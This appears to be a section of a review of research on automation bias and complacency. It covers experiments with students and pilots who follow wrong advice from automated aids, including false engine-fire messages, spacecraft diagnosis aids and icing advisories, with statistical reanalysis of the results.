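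The third group made 1.25 fewer errors on average than the group with ordinary training. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.3 to 2.2 fewer, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The third group also made 0.72 fewer errors than the must-verify group, with an interval from about 1.6 fewer to 0.2 more, and the must-verify group made 0.53 fewer than the ordinary group. Both of these differences could be due to chance. Telling people to verify and explaining the bias may each have reduced errors, but the experiment cannot clearly separate their effects, because everyone who heard the explanation also received the instruction.

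Perhaps the training helped with wrong directives and not with missed events because a directive itself reminds the student of the lesson, while nothing does so when the aid stays silent. But the two effects may not differ. Even if the training groups had averaged the same number of misses, the training could still have reduced misses by up to 0.9.

Even after the full explanation, participants followed 43 percent of the wrong directives. Conditions were unusually favorable for the training, since the test came within minutes of the lesson and participants could tell from the lesson what the experimenters were looking for. In practice, a pilot may not encounter a false message until nearly a year after a course.

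The "Verify" prompt had no significant effect on either kind of error. It appeared with both correct and incorrect directives, so it did not show which ones needed checking, and people soon stop reading a word that is always there. Here too, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. With 48 scores in each condition, it could not rule out a reduction in commission errors of up to about a quarter.

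### Airline crews in the mini-ACFS

The 2001 study examined the same questions in 48 airline pilots, who flew in crews of two. Wood (2004) gives the fullest later account in *Flight Crew Reliance on Automation*, a review for the UK Civil Aviation Authority.

This study had no solo control group, and according to Skitka's report, that was the main reason for running the student experiment. Any comparison between pilot crews and solo pilots therefore has to use the 25 pilots from the 1998 study, who flew at a different time and without the new training and prompts. Later papers nevertheless often cite the crew study as a comparison of crews with individuals. Cymek and colleagues, for example, list it with the student experiment as finding no obvious benefit of teams.

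The borrowed comparison is not much use for omission errors. Wood reports that pilots erred on 55 percent of the occasions when the automation was wrong, but gives that as a single figure for the 1998 and 2001 studies together. It matches the rate at which the solo pilots missed the three silent faults, so it probably comes from them and should not be used as an error rate for crews. If solo pilots miss 55 percent of faults, two pilots working independently would both miss about 30 percent. A separate figure for the crews would show how close they came to that.

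An event's importance affected whether crews noticed it. In Wood's example, they were more likely to notice the aircraft failing to capture its assigned altitude than an error with a radio call in the cruise. The other main predictor, performance on the earlier control flight, may reflect one vigilant pilot or a good way of sharing the work. An airline would want to know which, because good work-sharing is easier to teach than vigilance.

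Wood also describes pilots who recognised and acknowledged that the automation was not doing what they expected, but were still reluctant to correct it. Adding a second observer does not remedy this reluctance, yet the independence calculation assumes that once either person notices a fault, somebody fixes it.

### The false fire with two pilots

The one event that could lead crews to make a commission error was another false engine fire message, with no other sign of fire. By Wood's count, 19 of 20 crews shut the engine down (in another account, two crews left it running). The 48 pilots made up 24 crews, so about four crews probably had no usable trial of the event.

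This is strong evidence that a second pilot does not reliably prevent the error. The 95 percent confidence interval for the shutdown rate starts at about 75 percent. But it is almost no evidence about whether a second pilot helps at all, because the solo pilots had left so little room for improvement. Suppose 97 percent of pilots would shut the engine down if flying alone, and that either member of a crew can stop the shutdown by objecting. Two independent pilots would then both go along with it

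0.97 × 0.97 ≈ 0.94

of the time, or in about 19 crews out of 20. The crews did exactly what perfect redundancy would predict. A second check is worth little when nearly everyone who makes it gets it wrong.

After deciding to shut the engine down, the crews checked that they were shutting down the correct one. Pilots practise that check as part of the drill. It guards against pulling the wrong lever but comes too late to prevent a shutdown for a fire that doesn't exist. The crews were evidently willing to cross-check each other when the procedure called for it, which suggests that requiring a second sign of fire before the shutdown might do more than general advice to be careful.

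Neither training nor display prompts reduced the crews' omission errors. This agrees with the student experiment, although 24 crews were too few to detect much. If the experimenters divided them evenly among three kinds of training, each group had eight crews, and only an effect of about one and a half standard deviations or more would have had at least an 80 percent chance of being detected. The crew results also don't contradict the one success with students, the drop in commission errors. The crew experiment included only one false message, and almost every crew acted on it, so it could show only that training did not reliably prevent a shutdown.

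Phantom memory also occurred in crews. Pilots formed false memories even when a colleague had looked at the same normal gauges, and their questionnaire answers again did not match the shutdown.

Crew flights offer one way to investigate these memories that solo flights do not, because the pilots talk to each other. If a pilot misread the engine temperature at the time, the cockpit recording might contain a remark about it. A pilot who said nothing about temperature during the emergency but described a high reading afterwards more likely filled it in later. The crew result also gives accident investigators less reason to treat matching memories as corroboration. Two surviving pilots who both remember a high temperature may each have filled it in from the same training, without either having seen it.

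## Scenario and information-search experiments: why people follow a false directive

A second pilot rarely stopped a crew from shutting down a healthy engine, and the word "Verify" on the screen did not noticeably stop students from following wrong directives. Which remedies might work better depends on what people do between reading the message and acting on it. Skitka's group thought people may act without looking at anything else, which it called a short-circuited analysis, or they may look at the gauges, see that they contradict the computer, and discount them.

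Making the gauges easier to notice would help only people who had not looked at them. Skitka thought that if discounting were the cause, remedies would be very difficult, if not impossible, to construct.

### Three written scenarios

The group borrowed a method from research on biased judgment. People read a short story and answer a question about it. In one story, two travellers arrive at the airport 30 minutes late. One learns that her flight left on time, the other that hers was delayed and left three minutes ago. Both missed their flights, but many readers say the second will feel worse. Because the story supplies all the facts, a researcher can study how readers weigh them without having to check whether readers found them.

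In the aircraft scenario, 70 students imagined hearing a bang, feeling the aircraft handle badly and smelling smoke. The computer reported a fire in engine 1, while the gauges pointed to engine 2, a conflict modelled on the earlier checklist simulation. The experimenters first checked that the students understood which engine each source wanted them to shut down. Then they asked for a decision in 18 versions of the situation. The computer was right 50, 80 or 90 percent of the time, the gauges were too, and the nearest airport was either close or far away. (Some passages of Skitka's report give the highest reliability as 99 percent.)

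The other two scenarios had the same basic form. Sixty-nine students imagined driving home late in a car whose computer and gauges disagreed about whether the engine was overheating. They could pull over or keep driving, and the neighborhood was either safe or unsafe. Another 61 imagined supervising a nuclear reactor whose computer and gauges disagreed about whether the core was overheating. An emergency shutdown would cut off electricity to thousands of people for hours. If the core was overheating, leaving the reactor running might or might not release harmful radioactivity.

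Skitka scored each choice +1 if the student followed the computer and −1 if the student followed the gauges, so an average score of m means that students followed the computer a fraction (1 + m)/2 of the time.

| Scenario | Students | Average score | Choices that followed the computer | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 70 | 0.01 | 50.5% | 46% to 55% |
| Car | 69 | −0.01 | 49.5% | 43% to 56% |
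| Nuclear plant | 61 | 0.04 | 52% | 44% to 60% |

These null results are more informative than those from the crew experiments because the intervals are narrow enough to rule out a strong general preference for the computer. In the aircraft scenario, students mostly followed whichever source was more reliable, and the distance to the airport made no difference.

The average was zero, but individual students' scores in the aircraft scenario clustered around −0.33 and +0.33. Skitka took this as a sign that some people systematically prefer gauges and others prefer computers. The design suggests a milder reading, that students used the reliability figures sensibly and each had a consistent way of breaking ties. One source was more reliable in 12 of the 18 choices, the computer in six and the gauges in six, so a student who always followed the more reliable source would score zero on those 12.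 In the other six choices the sources were equally reliable. A student who always sided with the computer on these would end up with 6/18, or +0.33, and one who always sided with the gauges would end up with −0.33.

The overall average also dilutes any preference that appears only in ties. If students were otherwise guided by reliability, the interval for the tied choices alone would be three times as wide, from about 39 to 64 percent in favor of the computer. Skitka found a slight lean toward the computer in these choices, but it was not significant. The scenarios are therefore consistent with a modest preference when people have no other reason to choose, but not with people habitually overruling better evidence, as discounting would require.

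Personality tests did little to explain who followed the computer. Following it correlated with closed-mindedness in the aircraft scenario, intolerance of ambiguity in the car scenario and a preference for order in the nuclear scenario, all with coefficients of about 0.26. Each study tested about ten traits, and no correlation appeared twice, so these results may well be due to chance.

### A preference for acting

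In the earlier experiments, a preference for acting could have been mistaken for trust in the computer. To separate the two, Skitka reversed the two sources' reports for half the students in the car and nuclear scenarios, so that the gauges indicated trouble and the computer reported none.

The reversal had a large effect. In the nuclear scenario, the average score was 0.36 when the computer indicated a need for shutdown and −0.38 when the gauges did, which means that students shut the reactor down in about 68 percent of choices in the first case and 69 percent in the second. In the car scenario, students also tended to follow whichever source indicated a problem, in eight of the nine combinations of computer and gauge reliability.

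Skitka called this an action bias, because students sometimes acted on the less reliable source. But following the more reliable source is only the right rule when both mistakes are equally costly. Suppose that the computer, right 80 percent of the time, reports overheating, and the gauges, right 90 percent of the time, report none. If overheating was as likely as not beforehand, and the two sources err independently, the odds that the core is overheating are

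(0.8 / 0.2) × (0.1 / 0.9) = 4/9, or a probability of about 31 percent

A supervisor who faces a 31 percent chance of releasing radioactivity has a strong reason to accept a power cut. But that figure depends on the base rate, meaning how likely real overheating is in such a conflict before considering the reliability figures. If the base rate were only one in 1,000, the probability would fall to about 0.04 percent and the case for a shutdown would be much weaker. The students had no base rate, so it is hard to say that those who shut the reactor down were biased.

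The results for risk also suggest caution more than a bias toward action. Participants preferred a shutdown much more strongly when failing to act could harm the public than when it could not. In the car scenario, students preferred to stop in a safe neighborhood but showed no preference in an unsafe one, where stopping was itself dangerous. If they simply had an urge to act, they should have preferred to stop in both neighborhoods.

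The weaker preference for a shutdown when there was no health hazard is harder to explain as concern for the public, but leaving an overheating reactor running is expensive. A better test would make acting the reckless option, for example by having a computer recommend restarting a reactor while the gauges still show a fault. If people restarted it, "action bias" would be the better name for the effect.

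The scenarios are relevant to the false engine fire, where following the computer also meant taking the action pilots learn to regard as safe. A pilot might have responded just as quickly to an equally alarming gauge reading. The students' nearly equal response to both sources makes that more plausible, although they were reading about an emergency and had no drill to carry out.

### What the scenarios could not show

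Skitka inferred from these studies that commission errors come mainly from a failure to check. Students who saw both the message and the gauge readings did not generally favor the computer. The W/PANES students had also learned that the gauges were always right and that the aid could err. If they had noticed a gauge contradicting a directive, they should have followed the gauge, so those who pressed the wrong button had probably not checked the gauges.

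This inference is reasonable, but the experiment did not test the step that was thought to fail, because the scenarios gave participants the information they would otherwise have had to look for. A student read that "you check your engine gauges" and then read what they showed, whereas a pilot has to decide to look, find the right reading and recognize that it does not fit.

The stated percentages are another problem, because nobody tells a pilot that an engine warning is right 80 percent of the time and the temperature gauge 90 percent. The pilot has to judge this from training and experience, and may well believe that a computer combining dozens of sensors is more accurate than a single gauge. Someone with that belief could discount a gauge on the flight deck but not in a written scenario that says the computer is no more accurate than chance. In its later accountability experiment, which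 recorded whether students verified directives, the group did attribute commission errors partly to a belief that the aid's judgment was better.

An argument by elimination also has to cover every possible explanation, including that a person can look straight at a gauge and fail to take in what it shows. Skitka concluded that automated aids can bias how people use other information, but not necessarily how they process it. That distinction was hard to test with a questionnaire. Testing it requires an experiment that records which readings people look at and preferably also asks what they saw.

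### Recording which readings people opened

Dietrich Manzey and colleagues at the Berlin Institute of Technology ran a series of such experiments. Participants supervised a computer simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system, which regulated oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity. When a valve leaked or jammed or a sensor failed, an automated aid announced the fault, gave a diagnosis and, in most versions, recommended or carried out the repair.

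The program hid the tank levels, gas flows and history graphs until the participant clicked on them, then showed each for ten seconds. The researchers listed in advance the readings needed to confirm each diagnosis. They could then compare that list with the log of mouse clicks to tell whether a participant who followed a wrong diagnosis had opened the evidence against it.

The participants, mostly engineering students, spent about four hours learning to identify and manage the faults by hand before they used the aid, whereas participants in W/PANES had only ten minutes of practice. The experimenters warned them that the aid could be wrong and told them to check it. They also had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on a connection symbol whenever it appeared, so checking a diagnosis competed with other work.

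In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested 24 students and analysed data from 23. The diagnostic aid gave a wrong diagnosis for the last of 14 faults, and 74 percent of the students followed it. Of those who did, 80 percent had skipped at least some of the checks. The other 20 percent, three or four people, had opened all the information they needed to prove the aid wrong.

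The students who followed the wrong diagnosis had already been checking less. Over the first nine faults, all of which the aid diagnosed correctly, they opened an average of 49 percent of the relevant readings, compared with 89 percent for students who later caught the error. This is good evidence for a failure to check, because the researchers measured checking before the aid gave anyone a wrong diagnosis.

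Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, divided 56 students into four groups of 14. One group diagnosed every fault without an aid. The other three groups each had a different aid, which gave either a diagnosis only, a diagnosis with recommended actions, or a diagnosis followed by an automatic repair once the student approved it. After 18 correct diagnoses, each aid gave a wrong one.

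Eighteen of the 42 students with an aid followed its wrong advice, while only one of the 14 students without an aid misdiagnosed the same fault (Fisher's exact test, p of about 0.02). The wrong directives in W/PANES and the false fire in the mini-ACFS lacked such a comparison, which was possible here because people can diagnose a fault with or without advice. The fault itself was not especially hard to diagnose, so the wrong advice evidently caused most of these errors.

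But 11 of the 18 who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to reject it, so a simple failure to look cannot explain their error. Such cases were clearly not rare, but it is uncertain whether they are usually a majority, because the 95 percent confidence interval for that share runs from about 36 to 83 percent.

| Experiment | Followed the wrong diagnosis | Of those, opened all the necessary readings |
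|---|---|---|
| Bahner and colleagues | 74% of 23 | 20% |
| Manzey and colleagues, first experiment | 18 of 42 | 11 of 18 |
| Manzey and colleagues, second experiment | 11 of 88 | 5 of 11 |

The shares may differ partly because the groups differed in how much they checked. Bahner's students opened about 60 percent of the relevant readings on average, while the students in the 2012 paper's first experiment opened about 93 percent of the strictly necessary ones. These measures are not quite the same, but the second group seems to have checked more thoroughly. When nearly everyone completes the checks, skipped checks can explain fewer of the errors, and the rest must have some other cause.

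Manzey and colleagues found that students also checked less thoroughly when checking took more effort. They completed about 98 percent of the necessary checks when two readings were enough, but about 91 percent when they also had to operate a control and watch the result. The shortfall came mainly from the group whose aid carried out repairs by itself. They usually opened the readings but skipped the extra control actions. They also dealt with faults in about 21 seconds, compared with about 28 in the other two aided groups, although all three received the same diagnostic advice.

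### Looking without seeing

The first clue to why some students opened everything and still erred was how long they spent on each reading. Students who caught the wrong diagnosis spent longer than they had on earlier faults, presumably because something did not fit, while those who followed it spent no longer than usual. Manzey and colleagues took this as a sign of "looking but not seeing", the effect mentioned earlier in connection with phantom memory. But a person who noticed the conflict and dismissed it at once would not have slowed down much either.

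The second experiment, which used 88 students and the aid that carried out its own repairs, could distinguish these cases. The experimenters stopped the simulation as soon as a student had accepted or rejected the wrong diagnosis. They then asked which diagnosis the aid had given, which readings the student had checked and how the critical readings related to each other. A student who had seen the contrary evidence and discounted it should have been able to report it.

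Eleven students followed the wrong diagnosis, and six of them had not checked everything. Of the five who had, only one could correctly report the evidence against the aid, and that student gave no clear reason for following it anyway. Three others said the nitrogen flow had been at its standard level, as the aid's diagnosis implied, when it had been much lower. The fifth could not recall a critical relation between two readings, although the student had opened both according to the log. Among the 77 students who caught the error, only four failed to recall everything they had checked.

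So one error in 11 looks like deliberate discounting. With so few errors the estimate is imprecise, and the 95 percent confidence interval extends to about 41 percent, but discounting does not seem to have been the main cause. To that extent the experiment supports Skitka. It also shows that the original two explanations did not cover every case, because four students checked the evidence but apparently did not take it in, so their errors did not come from how they weighed it.

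The false reports of normal nitrogen flow resemble the pilots' phantom memories. Because these reports came within moments of the decision, slow reconstruction over the following hour cannot explain them, but a misreading, a quick guess or embarrassment still could.

The mouse log shows that a reading was on the screen, but not whether the student looked at it. The experimenters had told everyone to check, and some students may have clicked through the list to comply while thinking about something else. Similarly, a rule that pilots must call up the engine page before a shutdown would produce more complete checks, but some pilots would go through them without taking in the readings.

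(Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation*, had reported the same 88 students in 2010, so the two papers describe one experiment and do not confirm each other.)

### What people learn from meeting a failure

In the experiment with 88 students, the aid gave half of them a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. Only two of these 44 followed its wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with nine of the 44 who had not seen it fail before. Manzey and colleagues report the difference as significant, but Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.05, so the benefit of seeing an early failure could be much smaller than it looks.

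Contrary to the researchers' expectation, students who had received 20 correct diagnoses were no more likely to follow the wrong one than students who had received five. Trust rose with good experience, but a single early failure cut it sharply, and it took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. Students who experienced an early failure kept checking as their trust returned, opening about 97 percent of the necessary readings throughout the session, compared with 92 percent for the other students. A couple of hours is very short compared with a pilot's career, and checking might decline over months in a way that no laboratory session would reveal.

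The failure also has to be of the right kind. In the 2008 experiment, Bahner and colleagues let one group discover during training that the aid could miss a fault. The other group was told that failures might happen but saw none. The first time the aid missed a fault after training, 80 percent of the students who had only been warned made an omission error, compared with 18 percent of those who had already experienced missed faults. After experiencing that miss, the warned group's error rate at the next one fell to 22 percent, against 18 percent for the other group.

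Yet both groups were about equally likely to follow the wrong diagnosis. Students who had learned that the aid could miss faults looked at the readings more often when it reported no fault, but they did not check its diagnoses more carefully. With 23 students, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. In an earlier experiment by the Berlin researchers, encountering false diagnoses made people check diagnoses more, but it did not make them watch the system more closely between alarms. Airlines using this kind of training would therefore need to show pilots both a fault that the automation misses and a false message.

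In the 2008 experiment, participants who followed the wrong diagnosis had watched the system no less closely during quiet periods than the rest, and had made no more omission errors. This complicates Skitka's conclusion that omission and commission errors are both fundamentally problems of vigilance. Both may involve too little attention to the raw readings, but people who make one kind of error don't seem more likely to make the other.

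People benefited from experiencing a single failure of the aid, but in W/PANES the aid failed every five or six minutes and students still followed about two-thirds of its wrong directives. A likely reason for the difference is whether people found out about the failures. In the spacecraft simulation, a wrong repair left the alarm on, and the operator had to control the system by hand until someone ordered the right repair. Bahner's group also told students during training which faults they had missed. The W/PANES students received feedback on their practice runs but apparently none on the wrong directives they followed later, so a student who pressed the wrong button could carry on without learning that the aid had made a mistake.

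### Complacency under constant reliability

Parallel research on complacency also suggests that attention plays a role. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people complete four half-hour sessions of a flight simulation on a personal computer. Participants steered by hand and managed fuel while automation monitored for system malfunctions, and they were supposed to catch any it missed.

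The automation's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants with constant reliability detected about 33 percent of the automation's failures, compared with 82 percent for those with changing reliability.

Constant reliability seems to have mattered more than high reliability, since detection was also poor among people with the less reliable automation. When reliability stays the same, people have little reason to change how often they check, even if the automation is not very good. The W/PANES aid was right a fixed 88 percent of the time, so the students using it were in the condition that encourages complacency. Airline equipment is also constant in its reliability, and it is far more reliable than the aid was.

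When monitoring was the only task, participants detected failures very efficiently and the automation's reliability made no difference. This result is more telling for the theory, because if too much trust in the automation had caused people to miss failures, they should still have missed some when they had nothing else to do. They missed failures when steering and fuel management competed for their attention. Trust may still influence which task people neglect, because a person with three things to watch will naturally neglect the one that seems to need the least attention.

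The result suggests that reducing pilots' workload at critical moments may help more than telling them to be less trusting. The extra tasks don't excuse the misses, since pilots are still supposed to monitor the automation while flying. The experiment also doesn't show that monitoring alone is easy on a long flight, where boredom might become a problem after several hours.

### Attention as the common cause

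In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey argued that complacency and automation bias overlap, and that attention is central to both. Researchers had usually treated automation bias as a flaw in decision-making. Parasuraman and Manzey thought it also depended on people withdrawing their attention, as they had in the complacency experiments.

Their model includes a feedback loop. A person's habits, the workload and the reliability of the system determine how much attention the person gives the raw information. As long as the system works, attending to that information less has no bad consequences, so the person learns that this is safe and attends to it even less. Other researchers call this "learned carelessness". A failure that the person notices has the opposite effect. The spacecraft experiments fit this second half of the loop well, since one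 failure had a lasting effect on checking. They only weakly support the first half, because 20 good diagnoses produced no more errors than five.

The experiment with 88 students could have produced evidence against the attention model. This matters because a critic could object that nearly any error seems to confirm the model if skipping a check and looking at a reading without absorbing it both count as inattention. If the five students who checked everything had all reported the contrary readings correctly, that would have been strong evidence for discounting, but only one did. The model's defenders also do not claim that attention explains every case, and Manzey and colleagues still list active discounting as a cause.

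The review also concludes that both experts and novices are prone to automation bias, and that training or instructions cannot prevent it. They can reduce it, though. Skitka's students made fewer commission errors after an explanation of the bias, and the Berlin students made fewer after seeing the aid fail, but some people in both groups still followed wrong advice. If the underlying problem is limited attention, a warning can temporarily change where people look without increasing how much attention they have.

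### Is complacency a useful concept?

Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel objected to the term "complacency" in 2004, arguing that it is a folk model, an everyday label that seems to explain an error but only renames it. An investigator might say that a pilot failed to notice a wrong altitude because of complacency, then cite that failure as proof that the pilot was complacent. This explanation is circular, and no evidence could count against it.

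Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article on safety investigations, quotes a 2000 warning from Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki that calling behavior complacent amounts to blaming the operator for failing to detect a signal. An investigator who accepts that explanation may never ask why the display made the signal easy to miss.

By measuring monitoring separately from the error, researchers can test whether complacency explains commission errors or is just another name for them. Bahner and colleagues counted the readings students opened on the first nine faults and found that the count predicted who would follow a wrong diagnosis on the fourteenth. A similar prediction failed in the 2012 paper's first experiment, where the students who erred had opened about as many necessary readings as those who did not. Complacency measured this way therefore explains some commission errors but not others.

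Moray and Inagaki's other objection is harder to answer. To say that someone monitored too little, a researcher has to know how much would have been enough, and the best possible monitor will still miss things. A simple model shows why. Suppose an operator looks at a display every T minutes, each look costs c in neglected work, faults that the automation misses occur at a rate of λ per minute, and each costs h for every minute it goes unnoticed. On average a fault waits T/2 minutes before the operator sees it, so the total cost per minute is

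c/T + λhT/2

which is lowest when T = √(2c / λh).

A high miss rate alone does not prove complacency. Suppose each look carries a penalty of 1 unit and an unnoticed fault carries a penalty of 100 units a minute. If a fault occurs every 50 minutes, the operator should look once a minute to minimize the total penalty. If the automation improves so that a fault occurs every 5,000 minutes, the operator should look every ten minutes. If an experimenter counts a fault as missed after one minute, this ideal operator will miss nine faults in ten.

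The 33 percent detection rate in the 1993 experiment is open to this objection. Other participants detected 82 percent, so more was possible, but perhaps they watched the automation too much and neglected their steering. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* tries to settle this by assigning a penalty to each way of dividing attention in a flight simulation of this kind. In the model, the best strategy should be the same however reliable the automation is. Applied to earlier data, the model showed that people with constant, highly reliable automation had monitored in a way that incurred a higher penalty.

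That supports the charge of complacency, but it conflicts with the simple formula above, in which better automation justifies looking less often. The two calculations presumably count different losses. That doesn't make either one wrong, but a researcher who says pilots monitor "too little" has to defend the choice of losses as well as the data.

In a 2025 commentary, *The Sustained Attention Paradox*, Sharpe and Tyndall drew on psychology and neuroscience to argue that perfect vigilance is impossible. If they are right, airlines cannot reasonably expect crews to catch every silent fault, and investigators should not treat a single lapse as a character flaw. But a limit on attention that everyone shares does not explain why one group in the 1993 experiment caught 82 percent of failures and another caught 33 percent, so the difference has to come from the conditions under which they worked.

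A standard is easier to set for commission errors. The operator knows to look when a diagnosis appears on the screen, and in the spacecraft simulation two to four readings were usually enough to test it. An operator with time to spare should open them, and that judgment doesn't require a theory of optimal sampling. But the 11 students who opened every reading and still followed the wrong diagnosis met this standard, so a count of readings opened would not identify them as complacent.

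## Later simulator experiments with pilots

The Berlin spacecraft experiments included a group that faced the same fault without an aid, and they recorded what people checked. The Ames studies of airline pilots did neither, and each Ames pilot or crew received only one false directive. Later experiments with pilots fill some of these gaps, but none fills them all.

Nobody outside the original group appears to have published a direct replication, which would put new pilots through the same false fire message and three silent faults. The closest study is the group's own 2001 experiment with crews, which repeated the fire message and got almost the same result. Other researchers have tested the same idea with different aids. Their results are evidence about whether pilots in general follow bad advice, but they can't confirm the error rates from the mini-ACFS.

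### A flight planner that suggests a poor route

One of these tests is older than the main Ames experiment. In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) studied 30 pilots who had to find new routes with a computer's help. The researchers were concerned about "brittleness". Planning software relies on an incomplete model of the world, so it can fail in situations its designers did not anticipate. One version of the tool only let pilots sketch their own routes, while another proposed a route automatically.

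The pilots tended to favor the computer's early suggestions, even poor ones. This is probably because pilots have to study the storms before drawing a route themselves, but when they are given a route first, they can just check whether it looks acceptable and may never find out that a much better one was available.

Routes vary in quality, though, so a pilot who accepts a poor one has made a worse choice than necessary, whereas the Ames pilots responded to a fire that did not exist.

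### Icing advice, right and wrong

The most informative later test came from a University of Illinois project to build a "smart icing system", software that would detect ice on an aircraft and help the crew respond. Ice disturbs the airflow over a wing or tail, and enough of it makes the surface stall, or abruptly lose much of its lift. Wing and tail stalls call for nearly opposite responses, and the wrong one makes the stall worse. To recover from a wing stall, the pilot lowers the nose and adds power. In a tail stall, the nose drops by itself, and the pilot has to pull back and retract the flaps.

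Telling the two apart is difficult. Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002) describe a survey of regional airline pilots in which 93 percent said that they mainly detected ice by looking for it. Pilots can't always see every surface, and the tail is a particular problem. (Only 386 pilots answered out of the 6,407 who received the questionnaire, so the percentage may not be typical.)

In *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, Sarter and Schroeder (2001) tested a version of the aid with 27 commercial pilots. Each pilot flew 20 instrument approaches in a simulator that moved and reproduced the shaking ice can cause. Eight approaches involved ice on the wing, eight involved ice on the tail and four had no ice. Nine pilots flew without the aid. The other 18 flew with it, and its information was right 70 percent of the time, so it was wrong on about six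 approaches per pilot.

| Advice the pilot received | Encounters that ended in a stall |
|---|---|
| None | 30% |
| Accurate | 18% |
| Inaccurate | 89% |

Wrong advice nearly tripled the stall rate. No pilot experiment at Ames could have measured this. Each pilot received wrong advice several times, so the effect doesn't depend on a single alarming message.

Twenty-seven pilots is a small sample, and repeated approaches by one pilot are not independent cases. In the extreme case, each pilot either stalled every time or never did, and so counts as only one observation. Even then, the main result, a gap of 59 percentage points between wrong advice and no advice, would be more than three times its standard error. The 12-point benefit of accurate advice could easily be due to chance on the same assumption.

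These figures also give a rough idea of how reliable the aid would have to be. Let r be the share of encounters in which it is right. The expected percentage of stalls with the aid is

18.08 × r + 88.89 × (1 − r)

At the aid's reliability in the experiment, r = 0.7, pilots with the aid would stall about 39 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent for pilots without it. The two rates would be equal at an r of about 0.83. The students' scores in W/PANES gave a break-even reliability of about 0.80. The two values are close partly by luck, because missing a gauge and stalling an aircraft are very different kinds of error.

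The icing estimate is also rough for another reason. Nine unaided pilots flew 144 approaches with ice, and 30 percent of 144 is not a whole number, so the researchers must have calculated the percentage on some other base. If they included the ice-free approaches, for example, and nobody stalled on those, the unaided pilots stalled in 37.5 percent of the approaches with ice, which would change the break-even point.

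### Were the pilots wrong to follow the advice?

These pilots are harder to fault than those who shut down a healthy engine, who could have checked the false fire message against five normal indicators. The pilots in ice had a shaking aircraft, little time and perhaps no view of the ice.

The unaided pilots avoided a stall 70 percent of the time, which happens to equal the aid's reliability. To simplify, suppose that the pilot and the aid each identify the right response in 70 percent of encounters, independently. When they disagree, each is equally likely to be right, so a pilot can reasonably side with the aid.

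But pilots who gave the aid no more than equal weight would do better than the real ones did. Take the encounters in which the aid is wrong. The pilot's own judgment is also wrong in 30 percent of them, and in the other 70 percent pilot and aid disagree. If the pilot settles each disagreement by tossing a coin, the share of wrong responses is

0.30 + 0.70 × 0.5 = 0.65

The real pilots stalled in 89 percent of these encounters. The comparison is crude because some stalls come from slow or clumsy flying rather than a wrong diagnosis. Still, it suggests that the pilots either gave the aid too much weight or never made their own diagnosis once they had the computer's answer.

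Sarter and Schroeder also found that wrong advice did more harm in unfamiliar icing conditions. That fits the second possibility, because pilots who don't know what a condition should feel like have little to compare the advice with. The finding is also more useful than anything in the Ames studies about experience. Experience with the particular problem seems to help, but a pilot can fly for many years without encountering ice on the tail.

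### Status and command displays

Of the 18 pilots with an aid, nine had a status display, which showed where the ice was and left the response to the pilot. The other nine had a command display, which recommended what to do. With a command display, the pilot doesn't have to work out a response from the diagnosis, but doing so might help the pilot notice that the diagnosis doesn't fit the situation.

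Both displays helped pilots when they were right and hurt their performance when they were wrong, but the command display did more harm. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be the better choice in high-risk work unless designers can assume that the aid is perfectly reliable.

The distinction between reporting a condition and recommending a response is less clear in the Ames studies. The W/PANES aid recommended a response, and the automatic-sensed checklist recommended shutting down engine 1, so both worked as command displays. The false fire message only reported a condition, but pilots have practised the response to a fire so often that the message may also work as a command. If so, changing its wording would not help much.

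Bragg and colleagues, including Sarter, give designers a more flexible rule. They suggest that a command display may suit an urgent problem, such as a stall, even at the risk of some wrong actions. A status display may be better when a wrong action would have very severe consequences or when the pilot has more time. The rule is sensible, but designers can't use it to choose a display for the emergency in the experiment, because a stall on approach is urgent and the wrong response can destroy the aircraft.

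The difference between the displays also may not be real, since McGuirl and Sarter failed to reproduce it in a follow-up experiment in 2006. That failure isn't very surprising, because the first experiment had only nine pilots per display. With so few pilots, it had an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if the difference was at least about 1.4 standard deviations, and significant results from samples that small tend to exaggerate the true difference. The argument for status displays remains plausible, but one small experiment supports it and a second counts against it.

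### Showing how sure the aid is

In a follow-up study, *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) tested whether pilots would benefit from knowing a decision aid's current confidence level. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator, using an icing aid based on a neural network. Fifteen knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other 15 saw a display of its confidence level that updated as conditions changed.

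The pilots with the changing display had significantly fewer stalls. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely.

An overall figure is of little use to a pilot who has to decide about one particular encounter. Suppose that an aid is right 70 percent of the time, but that this average combines easy encounters, in which it is right 90 percent of the time, with an equal number of hard ones, in which it is right only half the time. Sarter and Schroeder's stall rates from 2001 then give these results:

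| What the pilot does | Easy encounters | Hard encounters | Average stall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has no aid | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Uses the aid every time | 25% | 53% | 39% |
| Uses the aid only in easy encounters | 25% | 30% | 28% |

If a pilot can tell the two kinds of encounter apart, the same aid goes from harmful to slightly helpful. The split between the two kinds is invented, and the table assumes that pilots can disregard an aid in front of them, which may be hard.

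The reversals point to a difference between icing and the engine fire. A pilot who responds wrongly to icing can feel the aircraft getting worse and has a reason to try something else. A pilot who shuts down a healthy engine gets no such warning, because the engine stops as expected and there is no fire. A confidence display might therefore help less with a false fire message, since it would have to change the pilot's mind before the shutdown.

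A display like this also depends on the aid's confidence level being lower when the aid is more likely to be wrong. If the confidence level is high when the aid is wrong, the display will encourage the pilot to follow the aid.

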